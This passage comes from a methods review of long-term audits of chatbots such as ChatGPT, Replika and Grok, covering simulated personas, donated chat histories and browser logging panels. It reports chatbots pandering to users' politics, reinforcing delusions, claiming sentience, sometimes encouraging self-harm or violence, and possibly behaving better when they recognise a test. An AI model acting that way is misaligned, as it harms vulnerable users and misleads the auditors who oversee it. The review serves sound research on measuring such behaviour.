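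Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their audit provides little evidence about long-term use. They used temporary chats, so they could not test memory, which they suspect contributes to the reinforcement of delusions, and they did not study repeated sessions. Many real sessions last far longer than 20 turns, and the team had not calibrated its simulated user against real conversations.

### Companion apps with a history

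Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, gave their invented users a past because companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, often treat new and established accounts differently. They tested Replika, one of the largest and longest-running of these apps. Their nine personas were one man and one woman for each of four conditions (depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and an eating disorder), plus a man from the incel community, an online subculture known for hostility toward women.

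Each persona first exchanged about 40 messages and replies with Replika about subjects such as childhood, work and hobbies. Nine risky scenarios followed, each with up to 15 turns. Four concerned the persona's own condition, and the other five, such as revealing financial details, were the same for every persona. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the user's messages. A checking module scored each message for style, relevance and continuity before it was sent, and triggered up to two rewrites if the score was below 0.8.

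Juneja and Lomidze classified 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful. The rate was highest for the personas with eating disorders, at 26.6%. About 91% of all replies supported or mirrored what the user had said. When a persona said it intended to do something risky, 72% of these supportive replies were harmful. The same procedure on Character.ai, another companion app, yielded harmful replies in 35.7% of 1,586 exchanges.

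Replika's overall rate probably understates the rate in the risky scenarios, because the 1,674 exchanges must include hundreds from the friendly introductions. Nine personas with nine scenarios of 15 turns would produce at most 1,215 exchanges.

The scoring is also less certain than it appears. GPT-5 labeled the replies as harmful or not, and its labels matched human labels in 86.8% of 250 checked exchanges. But if harmful replies were about as common in that sample as in the full set, labeling every reply harmless would have matched the human labels about 85% of the time. Readers need GPT-5's sensitivity and specificity to know how well it recognized harm.

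The main results include no figures for fresh accounts, so they don't show whether the 40 introductory exchanges made Replika more or less safe. The personas also went through the scenarios about their own condition before the shared ones. By the time the man with depression discussed his finances, his account already contained conversations about self-harm and suicide. A long-term audit that reused accounts this way would have the same problem on a larger scale.

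### Political personas on ChatGPT and Grok

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT and xAI's Grok adapt to a user's politics. They created five American personas, from the far left to the populist right, and used each with three tones (confrontational, curious and sympathetic). The personas discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote their messages, and the researchers ran each combination of persona and tone 100 times in January and February 2026.

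In *AI Pandering*, a simulated user argued for its position and ended the chat with one codeword if it judged that the chatbot agreed, or another if it judged that the chatbot never would. The paper reports that the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations.

Because the simulated user decided what counted as agreement, Bisbee and colleagues also used fixed questions, like the probes in a longer audit. After each conversation, they asked the chatbot six questions in the same session, identical for all personas. One was "Did many illegal immigrants vote in the 2020 US presidential election?" ChatGPT explicitly answered "no" to the most conservative persona 60–70% of the time, and to centrists and liberals more than 85% of the time. Grok's figures were about 65% for the most conservative persona and 75% for liberals. Asked whether vaccines do more harm than good,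 both chatbots nearly always said no to every persona. An audit that used only the vaccine question would have found almost no adaptation.

ChatGPT also adapted its answers to the personas on subjects unrelated to politics. The most liberal of the five personas received 39% of its recommendations for health-food restaurants, compared with the 20% expected if it had treated them all equally.

The audit gives some evidence of how fast a chatbot adapts within a session. Bisbee and colleagues measured how similar the chatbot's text was to the user's, on a scale where average scores mostly fell between 0.65 and 0.80. Each additional turn raised the score by 0.0016, or about 0.02 over 15 turns, and each later topic raised it by 0.0055. These effects were statistically clear but small, and they conclude that most of the pandering emerged quickly. If memory has a similar effect across sessions, an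 audit that first probes after four weeks could miss most of the change. The schedule for the nurse would then need an extra group of accounts, probed after the first session.

Bisbee and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper limit. Their simulated users expressed political views more clearly and consistently than most people do, which made it easier for a chatbot to infer their politics.

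### Few audits last for weeks

Audits that keep invented users' chatbot accounts running for weeks are rare. The closest example, by Jarin and colleagues, ran about 3,800 sessions on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. It measured what the chatbots stored, disclosed and deleted, but not whether their replies to comparable messages changed over time.

Repeated testing without personas is more established, though Metaxa and Engler write that most audits take place at a single point in time. They mention a four-month project that found sudden changes in answers about the 2024 US presidential election shortly before the vote. Such monitoring can reveal changes the provider makes, but it leaves out a user's accumulated history.

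Researchers have run longer persona audits on social media. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) collected data through a scripted TikTok account for 16 weeks in 2024. No published audit appears to have measured how a chatbot's replies to the same invented users change over months, with fresh accounts as a control.

### Where simulated users fail

A user simulator can gradually stop acting like its persona. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) instructed seven language models to play people with different levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each model talked with a neutral partner for 18 turns. After turns 6, 12 and 18, it completed a questionnaire about its own symptoms. At the same points, three of the seven models, as observers, rated the symptoms visible in the conversation so far. Both scales ran from 0 to 36.

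The models' descriptions of themselves barely changed, but observers' ratings fell between turns 6 and 18, by 3.5 points for personas with strong symptoms and 2.4 points for those with moderate symptoms. For strong symptoms, the drop was 5.5 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ratings at turn 18 also covered the earlier turns, so these averages probably understate how much the persona had faded by the end.

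Asking a simulator about its persona is a weak check on whether it stays in character. Juneja and Lomidze had their personas complete standard psychological questionnaires, and all scored in the severe or clinical range for their condition. This confirms that the model understood the description, but not that it kept behaving accordingly. Their module that checked each message is better suited to detecting lapses, and its decisions agreed closely with human judgments. In a long audit, restarting the simulator from the full persona description at every session should also keep the persona from gradually fading across sessions.

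A simulated user can also give up its position. Bisbee and colleagues worried that theirs might adopt the chatbot's views, which would make it look as if the chatbot was agreeing with the user. They had GPT-4o check every conversation for this. In most conditions the simulated user held its position in more than 85% of conversations, but the curious centrist persona abandoned its view on elections 11% of the time.

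Simulated users often keep talking when a person would stop. Kirgis and colleagues told theirs never to end the conversation and to restart it if it stalled. This ensured 20 turns for every opening, but real users might have stopped sooner. Simulated users that are allowed to end the conversation may also continue too long. In the financial-advice part of *PersonaChatBench*, those without a persona stopped after the first reply in 60% of conversations, while those with a persona did so in only 7%. Persona instructions alone can therefore greatly lengthen a conversation, though neither figure measures when people would stop. Auditors could instead base session lengths on real conversations.

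Some messages are implausible. In one of the Princeton conversations, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital while continuing to chat with GPT-5. The simulator's instructions were to treat the conversation as a single sitting and to avoid describing real-world actions.

Automated realism checks can catch some of these faults. Deng and colleagues used a model to check whether simulated users followed their persona and the facts they had been given. In the five areas where the model gave a verdict on each conversation, an average of 95.7% of conversations passed. But they caution that passing does not show that the simulator behaves like a human. A more demanding check would be to mix simulated messages with real ones and test whether people can tell them apart.

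Human-written scripts prevent the persona from fading and keep the messages identical across accounts. However, a fixed script cannot respond to what the chatbot says. If the nurse's next line is "the cheaper one, then" and the chatbot has recommended only one oven, the conversation stops making sense. A reasonable compromise is to have people write the probes and the opening of each session, and use a simulator only for the follow-up messages. The team should keep the simulator's version and instructions fixed, because a new simulator would change the messages mid-audit. An open-weight model is the safest choice because the team can keep its own copy.

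### Blocked accounts and recognized tests

Commercial chatbots have defenses against automated use, which Jarin and colleagues list among the difficulties of auditing them. Pasting messages by hand, as the Princeton team did, is slow but looks more like ordinary use. In a long audit, losing an account also means losing its history. If a company closes one of the nurse's accounts in week 9, the team has to build another nine-week history to replace it, so it should open spare accounts at the beginning.

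Blocking can also bias the results, because accounts that discuss self-harm or violence may be more likely to trigger a review. If these accounts disappear, data from the remaining ones won't accurately show how the chatbot handled risky conversations. Auditors should therefore report how many accounts they lost, from which personas and when.

A chatbot may recognize that it is being tested, and recent models do so more often than older ones. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, an audit will make it look safer than it is for real users. In studies of drift, this error can grow over time. If each new version recognizes invented users more often but treats real users the same as before, the audit will record a steady improvement that real users did not experience.

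Fresh accounts do not solve this problem and may make it worse, because a new account that immediately sends ten carefully worded questions looks more like a test than an account with weeks of ordinary conversation. If the chatbot behaves better only with the new account, researchers will mistakenly attribute the difference to accumulated context. Sending a few everyday messages before the probes would make the fresh accounts look less suspicious, but they would no longer be completely blank.

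The style of the messages can also reveal a test. Bisbee and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator's messages were more coherent and better organized than most real political chats, which tend to be shorter and more colloquial. Publishing the opening messages is another risk, because they can end up in the training data of later models. Auditors can keep their probes private until the study ends, phrase them as everyday requests and have people write them. They can check whether these precautions worked by asking the same questions through real users' accounts, as Wang and colleagues did with 800 people.

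## Donated conversation histories

Donated conversations took place before any researcher asked for them, so the study could not have changed how the user or the chatbot behaved. They can also be years old, while a scripted audit covers only the time since researchers opened the accounts. But the files researchers receive leave out some of what shaped the chatbot's replies.

### How a donation works

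To donate her ChatGPT history, the diver from the first example would first request an export in ChatGPT's settings or through OpenAI's Privacy Portal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, but OpenAI also offers the download to users elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the file can take up to seven days to arrive, and a link requested through the settings expires 24 hours after the user receives it. Users of ChatGPT Business and Enterprise cannot export their data this way, so studies miss many conversations on company accounts.

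The export includes a viewer that runs in the diver's browser, so she can read her conversations before she shares them. If she wants to leave some out, she should remove them from the downloaded copy. Deleting them in ChatGPT before the export would also work, but she could not get them back.

She then uploads the file to the researchers' website. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations this way from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for *How People Use ChatGPT*. A script on each donor's device removed names and contact details before the upload. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which draws on the same donations, mentions generic labels in place of names and locations. These labels protect donors, but they hide whether ChatGPT has started to call the diver by her name, which is one of the simplest signs of personalization.

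ChatGPT exports each conversation as a branching tree, with a new branch wherever the user edited a message or asked for another reply. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had to reduce each tree to a single thread for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, so they kept only the branch that the export marked as current. Researchers studying drift should keep the other replies too, because several answers to one message from one account give a direct estimate of noise. The estimate will be imperfect, since people probably ask for another reply mostly when they dislike the one they got.

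Finally, researchers label the messages, usually with a judge model, and plot the results by month. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella left out months with fewer than 20 conversations. Chatbot use can also vary with the time of year. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 American undergraduates donated their histories, and their use fell during spring break, the summer and the December holidays. For students, comparing one January with the next is therefore safer than comparing January with June.

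### What an export contains and lacks

| Item | Is it in a ChatGPT export? | What this means for studies of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and replies, with dates | Yes | Researchers can date a change |
| Name of the model that replied | Yes | It reveals a switch to a new model, but may not reveal an update under the same name |
| Ratings, shared links and files | Yes, but donors may withhold them | Ratings show what a user thought of a reply at the time |
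| Saved memory notes | Yes, when ChatGPT writes one during a chat | Researchers can date what ChatGPT stored |
| Memory drawn from past chats | Not in published descriptions of the export | Researchers cannot recover what ChatGPT had available on a past date |
| OpenAI's system prompt and filters | Not in published descriptions of the export | Researchers see only their effects |
| Deleted chats | No | Older months may be less complete |
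| Temporary chats | Only if the user saved them | Some of the most private conversations may be missing |

Deleted chats can create a false trend. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account immediately and users cannot restore it. Donors have had more time to delete a conversation from 2023 than one from 2025. If people tend to delete personal conversations, the older months will look less personal even when nothing has changed. Researchers could measure this by asking donors for a second export six months later and checking which conversations have disappeared.

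Temporary chats leave even less evidence. They never enter the history, as OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains, so a second export would not reveal them. In the donated data, someone who starts using temporary chats for health questions will seem to have stopped asking about health.

The contents of ChatGPT's memory at the time of a reply are the hardest part to recover. When ChatGPT saves a note during a conversation, the export records it, but the user can later delete the note on a settings page. The newer memory system continually revises its summary, and OpenAI lets some users switch between that system and the older list of notes, so two donors could have had different systems on the same day. Some plans offer a version history for saved notes, which donors could copy for the researchers. Otherwise, researchers would have to ask people to save their memory page at regular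 intervals, which would capture memory only from then on.

### InVivoGPT

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2026) used donated histories to study how conversations with ChatGPT changed over almost three years. Its dataset, InVivoGPT, contains 138,231 conversations from 300 people, with 825,672 turns, each made up of one user message and the reply to it.

The study recruited donors between July 2025 and January 2026 on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. Donors received $5 for their conversations and up to $7 more for a survey and other files. They needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity so the researchers could follow them over time, and the average donor's activity spanned nearly two years. These thresholds also exclude people who tried ChatGPT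 and left, including any who left because they disliked a change.

The analysis covers about 756,000 turns from January 2023 to October 2025, which GPT-4o labeled. To check the labels, two researchers annotated 50 conversations with 262 turns, and a third settled their disagreements. The table gives the agreement between people as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

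| What GPT-4o labeled | Agreement between people | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.71 | 70% |
| Users treating ChatGPT as human-like | 0.85 | 82% |
| ChatGPT presenting itself as human-like | 0.97 | 83% |
| ChatGPT's role (advisor, assistant or companion) | 0.78 | 72% |
| Personal data in the user's message | 0.88 | 79% |
| Whether ChatGPT steered the conversation | 0.83 | 75% |

People agreed almost perfectly on whether ChatGPT presented itself as human-like, but GPT-4o still got 17% of those labels wrong, so the vagueness of the category can't explain its errors. Karnam and colleagues compare the kappa and accuracy columns and conclude that people found the labeling almost as hard as GPT-4o did, but the two columns report different measures.

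The main trends were:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's messages that presented it as human-like | About 30%, around mid-2024 | About 60%, at the end |
| Users' messages that treated it as human-like | 20–30% | 20–30% |
| Conversations in which the user followed at least one of its suggestions | About 11%, before GPT-4o | Almost 50% |
| Participants who used it as a companion at least once in a month | About 40%, in May 2024 | Nearly 70%, by mid-2025 |
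| Average share of a participant's turns that were companion turns | 5.7%, in May 2024 | 9.1%, by mid-2025 |

The human-like category is broad. About two-thirds of the ChatGPT messages in it contained what the researchers call personhood claims, such as the word "I". About 37% expressed an inner state, as in "I am glad", and in 9% ChatGPT tried to build a relationship with the user, for example by sympathizing. A message could show more than one of these signs. In users' messages, the most common sign was the word "you", followed by polite words, greetings and slang.

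To measure steering, the study used GPT-4o to find ChatGPT replies that ended with a question or suggestion and check whether the user took it up. Over the whole period, ChatGPT tried to steer the user in about 43% of turns, and users followed slightly fewer than half of these attempts.

The steering trend is hard to interpret because longer conversations have more chances to contain at least one followed suggestion. If users followed a suggestion in 5% of turns, about 14% of three-turn conversations and 46% of twelve-turn conversations would contain one. Karnam and colleagues report that steered conversations got longer after GPT-4o arrived in May 2024. They take this as a sign that steering prolongs conversations, but conversations could also be more likely to count as steered because they are longer. Plotting how often ChatGPT makes a suggestion per turn separately from how often users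 accept would be more informative, because the first rate mainly reflects ChatGPT's own behavior.

### Did ChatGPT change, or did its users?

Karnam and colleagues attribute the rise in human-like messages to changes in the model, because the rate in users' own messages stayed level. That is weak evidence, since the rate measures how people address ChatGPT, not what they talk about. Someone who asks "Can you fix this code?" in 2023 and "Can you tell me why I feel so alone?" in 2025 uses "you" once in each message, although the topic has changed.

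The study also found that users did change. Conversations on GPT-4o contained 52% less programming, 33% more about health and 186% more roleplay than those on GPT-3.5. The share of participants who revealed personal data rose from 60–70% to more than 90%. Users revealed such data in 26% of turns in which ChatGPT presented itself as human-like and 20% of other turns, but this difference doesn't show whether the human-like behavior encouraged disclosure or the reverse.

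The size of the rise is better evidence that ChatGPT changed. A shift in topics alone could raise the rate from 30% to 60% only if some topics had rates of at least 60% and others had rates of 30% or less, but Karnam and colleagues found similar rates across topics. Changes within a topic could still contribute to the rise, for example if people who once asked about vitamins now ask about a frightening diagnosis.

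Companion use is too rare to explain much of the 30-point rise in the rate of human-like replies. Its average share of turns grew by 3.4 percentage points, which would add only 3.4 points to the overall rate even if every reply to a companion turn were human-like and no other reply were.

Voice use is even rarer. Users treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of voice turns, 13.7% of other turns and 14.2% of all turns, which implies that voice made up about 2% of turns. Voice may have been several times as common at the end of the period, but even that would not explain most of the rise.

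Longer conversations are harder to rule out as a cause, because the study does not report how human-like ChatGPT was at each point in a conversation. If ChatGPT becomes more human-like as a conversation goes on, longer conversations would raise the average even if OpenAI changed nothing.

Memory is also difficult to rule out as a cause. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, one month before GPT-4o, and the human-like rate began to climb soon after both. A later change to memory could help separate the two. ChatGPT gained access to all past chats on April 10, 2025, according to *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum. If the rate jumped that week in long-established accounts but not in new ones, that would point to memory.

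Mistakes by GPT-4o probably do not account for the rise either. If it was 83% accurate on both human-like and other messages, correcting for its errors changes 30% and 60% to about 20% and 65%, which makes the rise larger. But the published accuracy figures do not separate early replies from late ones, so GPT-4o may have judged one group more accurately than the other.

Some of the rise in human-like messages may come from the same replies that raised the steering measure. A reply that ends with "Would you like me to make a packing list?" counts as steering because it makes a suggestion, and as human-like because it refers to ChatGPT in the first person. If OpenAI made such endings more common, both measures would go up. That would still be a change by the provider, but a less worrying one than a chatbot that increasingly claims to have feelings.

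Researchers with access to InVivoGPT could separate most of these explanations:

| Possible cause | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Users sent different kinds of messages | The same user's messages of the same kind, early and late |
| Conversations got longer | Only ChatGPT's first reply in each conversation |
| More people used voice | Typed conversations only |
| ChatGPT had stored more about users | Replies in the same week to new and old accounts that used the same model |
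| More replies ended with an offer | Replies with the closing offer removed, and a separate count for each sign of human-likeness |
| Early and late months came from different people | Each participant's later replies against her own earlier ones |
| GPT-4o judged newer replies differently | Hand-labeled samples from both ends of the period |

Researchers could also plot the rate by week and look for jumps that appear in accounts of every age within days of a release. OpenAI publishes figures on topics, based on a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026. Comparing the donors' topics with these figures would show whether the donors' interests shifted in the same way as other users'.

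Changes by OpenAI probably caused most of the rise, based on the published evidence. Topic, companion use and voice each had too small an effect to explain it, and the timing fits the release of a new model. But the evidence does not show whether the cause was the model itself, its system prompt or the new memory feature.

### Use and health advice in four countries

The donations Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected give clearer evidence that users changed. They sorted conversations by whether the user was seeking information, delegating a task or expressing something, such as a feeling. Over three years, expressive conversations rose from a few percent to about a fifth or more of the total in every country. The share also rose within individual users, so new kinds of users can't fully explain the increase. People may have become more expressive on their own, or a friendlier chatbot may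 have encouraged them.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses the same histories to look for changes on the provider's side. The researchers found 15,555 health conversations and had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the safety of ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7. They classed a conversation as high-risk if its least safe reply scored 3 or below, and about one in five were. Using the model names in the exports, they found that the high-risk share rose with each step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria.

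These results do not show that newer models give worse advice, because people used the newer models later, when they may have been asking riskier questions. Scoring a conversation by its worst reply also makes longer conversations look worse, since they have more replies. Counting conversations with at least one followed suggestion is skewed by length in the same way. A fairer comparison would use each model's first reply to similar questions.

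To account for each user's history, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then had a language model extract lasting health-related facts, such as chronic illnesses, from the user's earlier conversations. The judge re-rated the same replies with those facts in view. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations previously rated safe were now rated unsafe for that user. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, because an exercise plan that suits most people can be dangerous for someone recovering from surgery.

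The profile contained everything relevant that the user had revealed, whether or not ChatGPT could still draw on it. A dangerous reply might mean that ChatGPT ignored a stored illness or that it had no access to that information. The profile also grows over time, giving the judge more of the user's illnesses to check replies against each month. This measure could therefore show ChatGPT's replies becoming less safe even if its advice stayed the same.

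### What ChatGPT stored about donors

To separate these cases, researchers need to know what ChatGPT stored. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) recovered part of this record from the exports of 80 people in InVivoGPT. When ChatGPT saved a note, it called an internal tool named "bio", and the export included a message that the context had been updated. Dash and colleagues searched for these messages and traced each one back to the note and to what the user had just written. They found 2,050 notes from 65 of the 80 donors.

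ChatGPT wrote 96% of the notes without a detected request. The researchers detected requests by searching users' messages for terms such as "remember" and "save". They list only English terms, although 60% of the 80 donors lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so they may have missed some requests. ChatGPT probably did write most of the notes unasked, because Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found an even higher share, 99.4%, among 12,112 notes from 766 donors.

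GPT-4o labeled 28% of the notes that Dash and colleagues collected as containing personal data under the GDPR's definition, and 7% as containing specially protected data, such as health or religion. Among participants with notes, about 35% had notes containing health information. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time. It also found psychological information in 52% of the notes, mostly about what users wanted. One note recorded that a user had felt lonely despite having friends and family. In Garimella's larger collection, about 65% of notes contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. But more than a quarter of his donors had notes that identified other people, who had not consented.

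Dash and colleagues also checked whether the notes were accurate. On average, 84% of a note's words appeared somewhere in the user's history, which they report as 84% of notes being grounded directly in what users wrote. The average was 47% when they searched only the message that triggered the note, and it rose as they searched more text. A long enough history will contain most common words, so this overlap is weak evidence that the notes are accurate.

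The other check is more convincing. GPT-4o compared each note's meaning with the user's history and rated 77% of the notes as directly stated or fairly paraphrased, and 4% as unsupported. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else.

Neither study measured how the notes affected later replies. Because the notes are dated, researchers could compare the replies a user received before and after ChatGPT saved a particular fact, with replies to similar questions from other users during the same weeks as a control. Garimella proposes a cleaner experiment, in which researchers would create several memory profiles and ask the same questions with each. Both studies predate the memory system that OpenAI introduced in June 2026, which may not leave a dated note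 for each thing it stores.

### Histories from 19 people who reported harm

General collections of histories contain few severe cases, so Moore and colleagues, in a Stanford-led study, sought out people harmed by chatbots. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they recruited participants through a survey, personal referrals, journalists and the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI. They excluded histories that were not in English, were hard for them to read or showed no sign of delusion. The final 19 histories contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One participant had died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

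A team that included a psychiatrist read samples of the histories and drew up 53 codes, which they refined to 28. The codes cover behavior by both users and chatbots, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. Gemini 3 Flash read each message with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. Most codes needed a score of 7 to count as present, but codes about self-harm and violence needed a 9.

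Moore and colleagues checked these labels on 560 messages, each rated by three people. Gemini matched the majority 77.9% of the time, and most of its errors were false positives. It wrongly flagged 116 messages, but missed only 8 of the 191 in which raters saw the code. Accuracy also varied between codes. Raters confirmed 13 of the 14 messages that Gemini had flagged as a chatbot's claim to sentience, but only 4 of the 13 flagged for giving the user or the user's ideas grand significance.

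That difference affects how far readers can trust the main results. Averaged across participants, 21.2% of chatbot messages implied that the chatbot was sentient, which is probably about right. The 37.5% figure for grand significance is probably much too high. About 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and every participant expressed romantic interest or friendship toward the chatbot.

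When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages at the same stage. This does not show that romantic replies kept people talking, because a user who was already absorbed might have both sent romantic messages and stayed longer. Both results pool messages from all participants, one of whom supplied 31% of them.

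The results on suicide and violence rest on even less data. Two researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent ones. Only three participants had five or more confirmed messages about suicide, and only two had that many about violence. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. The paper gives two different figures, 17% and 33.3%, for how often the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence. The researchers did not check every chatbot reply by hand. In the validation sample, people confirmed only 3 of the 10 replies that Gemini had flagged as facilitating self-harm, and 3 of the 10 it had flagged as facilitating violence.

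The study offers little evidence on long-run drift. Eight of the 19 histories arrived as PDF or Word files, which did not identify the model, and the PDFs had no message dates. Of the messages with a known model, 81% came from conversations with GPT-4o, and Moore and colleagues had too little data to compare it with GPT-5. They also did not test whether a chatbot encouraged users' delusions more as their histories grew.

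The study also cannot show how common such harm is. The researchers chose people because they had reported harm and then kept only histories with signs of delusion, so the sample would look the same whether one user in a hundred had this experience or one in a million. To estimate prevalence, they would need histories from many people recruited without regard to harm.

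## Browser extensions and logging panels

A logging panel records conversations as they happen, so it can keep chats that would be missing from a later export. The recorder is often a browser extension, a small program that can read and change the pages a browser displays. It has to work for months on a website that someone else controls.

### How an extension records a chat

A browser extension can record chats by reading the web page. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, an extension that does this on the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites. When the user opens a chat, BITE adds a script to the page that finds the sections of code containing messages and copies their text. Each website arranges its pages differently, so the extension needs separate instructions for each.

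Chatbots display a reply a few words at a time, so the extension also has to recognize when the reply is complete. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes an extension that reads chats to warn users about risks. It waits until the text has stopped changing for 1.5 seconds and the website no longer shows that a reply is in progress. It then makes a fingerprint from the conversation's identifier and the latest message and reply, and skips any exchange whose fingerprint it already has. Without this check, a recorder could save an old chat as new whenever the user reopened it, and replies from January could appear in the data for June.

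The other way is to copy the network traffic. A chatbot's page uses standard browser functions to send the user's message and fetch the reply, and an extension can replace these functions with versions that keep a copy. SC Media's *Expert flags misuse of AI chatbot messages* describes free ad blockers and similar add-ons that may use this technique to collect chats for sale. Such a recorder still works when the page layout changes, although a new traffic format would affect it. The traffic may also include details that the page hides, such as the exact model name. But it doesn't show what the user saw, because the page can hide or rearrange what it receives.

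Each exchange then needs a time and a set of identifiers. *GESIS Surf* (Ramirez, Mangold and Stier, 2026) describes a general web recorder from the German research institute GESIS. The recorder has run with more than 1,000 people for over two years. It gives nested identifiers to each browser session, window, tab and website visit, so researchers can reconstruct the order of events. It also stores the current consent version and collection settings with every record. A team studying drift would want to add the model name, the subscription plan and whether memory was on.

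GESIS Surf filters data on the participant's own computer before uploading anything. It copies the whole page for an ordinary website, but for a bank it can keep only the site's name and a record of clicks and scrolling. Participants can also pause recording for 15 minutes at a time. The extension stores data on the computer until it can upload them, which can prevent data loss if the connection drops. Rules for whole websites work less well for chatbots, because a user may discuss her camera and her health at the same address. A chatbot recorder has to filter the text itself, for example by replacing names with labels.

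### What a recorder adds to an export

Suppose the diver installs a recorder in April and deletes a chat about a medical test in May. An export in June would not contain that chat, but the researchers' log would. The log can also include temporary chats and anything displayed around a reply, such as a warning or an advertisement. Capturing regenerated replies is a smaller advantage, since ChatGPT's exports already include them.

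Researchers can ask panel members to open their chatbot's memory page every week so that the extension can save it, or to send a probe on a set day. They can also use a panel to link the chatbot's replies to what people do next. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) combined chats, searches and browsing from a commercial panel to study whether people look up the brands that a chatbot names.

However, a recorder starts only when someone installs it. For the diver, it would miss everything from January to March, when the chatbot first received information about her equipment. The best remedy is to collect one export from each member when they join and another when they leave. The first covers the missing months, and the second covers the same period as the log, so researchers can check that export and the log against each other.

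### Research extensions in use

Northeastern University's *National Internet Observatory* is a broad study of what people see online. Its browser extension records which websites participants visit, copies pages from selected sites and saves some embedded content, such as advertisements and social media posts. The March 2025 version could record ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. The extension's Chrome Web Store page lists about 6,000 users. Participants also answer a survey, and approved researchers can analyze the data only inside a secure environment run by the project.

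The *Chatbot Data Donation Tool*, whose developer uses a Stanford University email address, is much smaller. Its store page lists 16 users, a last update in November 2025 and no publications. It collects "chat history on chatbot platforms", so it may work more like an export than a live recorder. Carnegie Mellon University's *PrompTutor* records chats on ten platforms for education research, and lets people turn off collection, view their data and request its deletion.

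SearchLog, a browser extension from RMIT University in Melbourne, records laboratory sessions (He, Xia and colleagues, *SearchLog*, 2026). It is designed to save searches, clicks, scrolling, typed words and copies of result pages. It also captures AI-generated answers in Google and Bing, including conversations in Google's AI Mode, but support for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is only planned. The published results are from technical tests, in which the extension correctly recorded all six kinds of session that testers tried, such as searching in several tabs. A laboratory session can show how someone uses an AI answer that day, but not how the answers change over months.

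Eight people used BITE for two weeks, and it captured 182 conversations. BITE prompted them to rate some replies immediately and again after a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 conversations with both ratings, and it fell in 32 of those 40. The replies had not changed, so people can lose trust in a chatbot without any drift. The evidence is weak, though, because Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five qualities in a very small group, and only the result for trust was statistically significant (*p* = 0.045).

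### State of the Prompt

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, published in October 2026, used data from a much larger panel of 73,852 people in the United States, who shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations.

Rutgers University describes an opt-in research panel on the project's home page, but does not name who recruited the members or explain how their chats reached the researchers. Commercial panels use several methods. MFour, a market research company, collects prompts and replies through its survey app. Verso has people connect their OpenAI accounts. The panel behind *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) paid members to contribute their ChatGPT or Gemini histories and did not monitor them in the background. Readers need to know which method a panel used because contributed histories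 would lack deleted chats, and a browser extension would miss chats on phones.

So far, the Rutgers project has mostly studied the users. A language model assigned each conversation one of 28 main subjects after reading only the user's messages. One working paper measures how people reacted to ChatGPT's answers about politics. Only 19% of political conversations contained any reaction, and users asked for evidence in 0.22%. None of the four reports listed in October 2026 is about changes in ChatGPT's replies.

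If the researchers have kept the replies, the panel would be well suited to detecting changes that providers make to their chatbots. It averages about 65,000 conversations a week, or roughly one per adult, so few come from the same person. If 20% of replies in a week contained flattery, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points. The data also cover August to October 2025, the period in which the Princeton team found that the API version of GPT-5 reversed its behavior. Researchers could use the panel's replies to check whether ordinary users experienced the same reversal.

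An analysis of replies would have to account for seasonal changes in what people ask. Questions about schoolwork rose in late August and fell by half over the winter break, which would change the average reply even if ChatGPT stayed the same. The analysis would also have to define each subject the same way throughout. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, but a classifier that checked every conversation for health counted 22% as being about it. If a team switched from the first definition to the second midway, health questions would seem to have doubled.

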